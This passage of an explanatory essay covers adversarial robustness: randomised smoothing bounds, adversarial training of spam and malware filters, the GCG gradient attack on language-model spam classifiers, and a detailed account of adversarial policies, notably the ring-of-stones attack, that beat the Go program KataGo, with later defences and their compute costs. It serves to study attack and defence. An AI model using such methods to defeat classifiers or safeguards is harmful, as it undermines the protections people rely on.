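Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, scales to larger networks. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies, above one half, get the most common label, no change with a straight-line (ℓ2) size below

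R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that exceeds a share p of all values. For p = 84 per cent it is 1.

With σ = 0.5, the noise moves the hundred-feature filter's score by about 0.5. The malicious item scores 0.5 without noise, so it stays above zero in 84 per cent of noisy copies, and R = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Shifting each of the 100 features by 0.05 brings the score to zero, and that shift has an ℓ2 size of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. For this filter, the guaranteed radius therefore equals the distance to the boundary. In practice, the owner can only estimate p from a limited number of copies and has to allow for the error.

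The guarantee covers smaller changes to pictures than it may appear to. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by only 0.009, or about 2/255. Covering a change of 8/255 to every value would take a radius of about 1.7. More noise extends the radius but makes the copies harder to label, which lowers accuracy. An owner therefore has to choose between a modest guarantee and higher but unproven accuracy.

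### Spam and program files

For a program file, the main difficulty is deciding which changes to train against. Suppose an attacker can raise each of the filter's ten text features, which all have a weight of −0.1, by up to r. The worst-case score of a malicious file then falls by 10 × 0.1 × r = r. If adversarial training allows r to be large, the only way to keep the loss down is to move those weights to zero or above. The filter would then learn, without being given it, the rule that could have protected Cylance, under which text can count against a file but never in its favour. A budget copied from image research, such as 0.03 per feature, would barely change the weights.

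Spam filtering offers more direct evidence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses experiments in which Howe and colleagues trained language models of different sizes to recognise spam, then trained them further on adversarial messages. The attack, called GCG, uses gradients to find a string of text that changes the model's classification. A model ten times larger needed about four times as much computation, including the search for adversarial messages, to bring the attack's success rate below 10 per cent. As a share of the computation used to build the model, this fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

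This takes far less computation than on CIFAR-10, but the models had already learned a great deal about language before the defence began, and the target applied to one attack with a fixed amount of search. Models trained against a weaker attack that tried random text did not reach the target against GCG at any size. Training against the wrong opponent is also a problem for the Go program KataGo. For the large AI systems now in general use, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". It reports that developers have made their safeguards much harder to get past, but that human experts and automated attacks can still do so consistently.

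## KataGo: a public Go program and the players trained to beat it

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, plays the board game Go better than any person. In 2022 researchers trained a far weaker program that beat it in almost every game. This was surprising because KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, and training against an opponent that was always equally strong and trying to win seemed likely to leave few weaknesses.

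In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move, called its policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning, called its value. Before it moves, the program searches ahead, and each position it examines counts as a visit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits per move it is stronger than any human.

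Wu publishes every version of the network, so an attacker can play against it in private, with no query limits or account bans. Wang and colleagues made a grey-box attack, in which they could submit any position to the network and read its output but did not use its weights or gradients.

### Training against one opponent

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that makes a particular opponent play badly. To find one, Wang and colleagues trained a small new network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

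They also changed how the adversary searches. At each position x, an ordinary search follows the move c with the highest

average value(c) + α × policy(c) × √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

where N counts the positions already searched from a given point, and α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has explored less. On the opponent's turns, the ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses in the same way. The adversary's search instead draws the opponent's moves from KataGo's own policy.

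Suppose a trap gives the adversary a 95 per cent chance of winning if KataGo overlooks it and 10 per cent if KataGo finds the right reply. An ordinary search that finds the right reply rates the trap at about 10 per cent. If KataGo's policy plays that reply only one time in 20, the modified search rates the trap at 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 10, or about 91 per cent.

An adversary with random weights would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later gave KataGo more visits.

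### Passing too soon

The first adversary beat the strongest KataGo network of the time in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board. KataGo surrounded those stones but passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed too. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules in use an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, so KataGo lost.

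Some Go players suggested that KataGo was following the human custom of agreeing to remove hopeless stones before counting. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. KataGo also misjudged its chances in a sample of 250 games, estimating after its last move that it had a more than 99.5 per cent chance of winning, but losing 247 of them.

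The team then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch introduced a new weakness, because in some positions any move loses stones, so passing is correct. Another adversary learned to set up such positions. It beat the patched program consistently but lost to the original.

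### The ring of stones

Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced a more serious attack, which also worked on the unpatched program. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how it works:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones.
2. KataGo surrounds the group with its own stones, which join up in a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
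4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere.
5. The adversary occupies the last empty point next to the ring and captures it.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table gives results against the unpatched program. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

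| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

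Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most 14 per cent as much compute. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half the compute of the later one, already won 94 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

KataGo beats human amateurs, the adversary beats KataGo, and the amateurs easily beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's results against strong players therefore did not reveal the weakness.

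### Other programs and human players

The attack at first transferred only weakly to other Go programs. Without further training, and with its search still predicting KataGo's replies, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These few wins are notable because the best human players almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that other people ran on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play begins. With that advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against several leading programs.

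Ke Jie, one of the best players of the past decade, claimed in a livestream that people can beat top Go programs by playing messily and pretending to be weak, even when the program starts with nine extra stones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His method resembles Pelrine's, but a remark in a livestream is much weaker evidence than Pelrine's recorded games.

KataGo is much harder to beat with conventional play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He concentrated on territory in the deciding game and said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, an account of the game he lost, quotes him as saying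 that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". By contrast, Pelrine could beat an older version while giving it nine stones.

### Training KataGo on rings

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent and added more positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits per move.

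Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on the KataGo network of December 2023. A further version of the ring attack won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, which used no ring, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

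Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent and the two-stone trick's from 91 per cent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 75 per cent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

### Repeated rounds and a different network

Wu's training games started from positions chosen by hand. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process, starting from the 2022 KataGo network. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18 per cent of its games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve its general strength.

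The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The adversary from the last round, which it had not trained against, won 59 per cent at 4,096 visits. Every adversary still used a ring, but they varied its size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. These variations are minor to a human player, and one who knows how to beat one adversary almost certainly knows how to beat them all, but the network did not generalise in this way.

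The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs entirely on games against itself. It reached professional level, winning two of three games against professionals, but a retrained ring adversary beat it 78 per cent of the time.

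The table compares the defences. The last column gives the total computation used to train the new adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of that used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation, so the original attack appears as 10 per cent instead of 14.

| Program | Win rate of an earlier adversary | Win rate of the new adversary | New adversary's computation |
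|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | none existed | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | a few per cent | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because it was trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary's total includes the 2,223 GPU-days of the original attack. Training the adversary further against the new target took about 410 GPU-days, still nearly three quarters as much as the transformer's own training. The result shows that transformers can have the weakness, but not that an attacker could find it with little computation. Tseng and colleagues also note that another team's mixture of the two network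 types was more robust against a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

### Why self-play left the gap

With the convolutional design ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely explanation. KataGo trained mostly against itself, so its opponent usually had the same strengths and blind spots. If neither side tried to capture a large ring, KataGo had little chance to learn that its judgement of rings was wrong.

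The hundred-feature filter can have a similar blind spot. Suppose it has 20 extra features that are zero in every training item. Their weights stay at their random starting values during training, say −0.3 for one of them. These weights don't affect the results of tests on ordinary items. An attacker who sets the feature with weight −0.3 to 2 lowers the malicious item's score by 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1, so it passes. Training on items like this would correct that one weight and leave the other 19 unchanged.

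Ordinary testing measures average-case performance, which is how well a system does on typical inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs an attacker would choose. The filter's average-case performance would be the same with or without the bad weight. KataGo's average-case performance is superhuman, but it loses these games nearly every time through mistakes that amateurs could avoid, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring.

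### Attacks without a perturbation budget

The adversary plays legal moves, each of which changes the position KataGo has to judge, rather than altering an existing input. A validity check like those that could help with program files would reject none of these moves. There is also no natural limit ε on the size of the change, since the adversary's stones may end up anywhere on the board. Robust image networks have a guarantee or a test score for changes of a stated size, but the equivalent for Go would have to cover every position an opponent can reach.

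Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness in other ways. One is whether a program makes game-losing mistakes that a competent person would avoid. Every defended program they tested makes such mistakes. Another measure is how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. An attacker can always win half the games by training an equally strong program from scratch, so a 50 per cent win rate never has to take more computation than training the target did.

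Go should be easier to defend than image classification in one respect. A robust filter or image network may have to give up useful but fragile features, whereas Tseng and colleagues see no such fundamental conflict in Go. In practice, their nine-round program was still weaker than the undefended 2022 network, losing 66 per cent of its games against it at 4,096 visits.

They argue that if programs this strong cannot be made robust in a game with fixed rules, open-ended applications will probably be harder to protect. This argument is weaker if self-play caused the problem, because many other AI systems learn from broad collections of human data. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Neither team tested training against a varied population of opponents, or methods designed to directly find a strategy no opponent can exploit. A method of the second kind has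 worked in the board game Stratego, which has far more possible games than Go.

### What the next attack costs

Defenders can reply that their work has made attacks harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the researchers who tested the three defences, says that finding the new attacks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo. The best evidence comes from the nine-round program. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, a new adversary that had no access to the intermediate rounds won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The original adversary, after 1,206 GPU-days, had won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the patched but otherwise undefended KataGo.

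This difference may not last. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so a stalled adversary may still improve. The adversary from the ninth round also won 42 per cent of games against the same program at 65,536 visits, although its training, including the earlier rounds, took over five times as much computation.

The compute needed to beat KataGo's official defence has not risen steadily. The attack on the May 2023 network took 1,155 GPU-days of extra training, the ring attack on the December network took 1,098, and the attack on the May 2024 network took 293. Tseng and colleagues attribute the last drop partly to a better training schedule and to luck, so it does not prove that the defence had become weaker. But it does show that an attacker can save most of the compute by starting from an older adversary. Their tests ended with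 the networks of May 2024 and did not include the larger ones KataGo began to release that month.

Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack therefore takes far less compute than finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but finding that many would take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches, without training an adversary, for situations in which a game-playing program fails. If it works on Go, it could make finding attacks much faster.

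They also suggest a program that keeps learning while attackers train against it. This might help a company that runs a Go program on its own servers. It would help KataGo less, since downloaded copies stay fixed.

The computation needed to find an attack limits human players only until someone publishes the games. A human expert could reproduce several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand, as Pelrine had done with the original attack.
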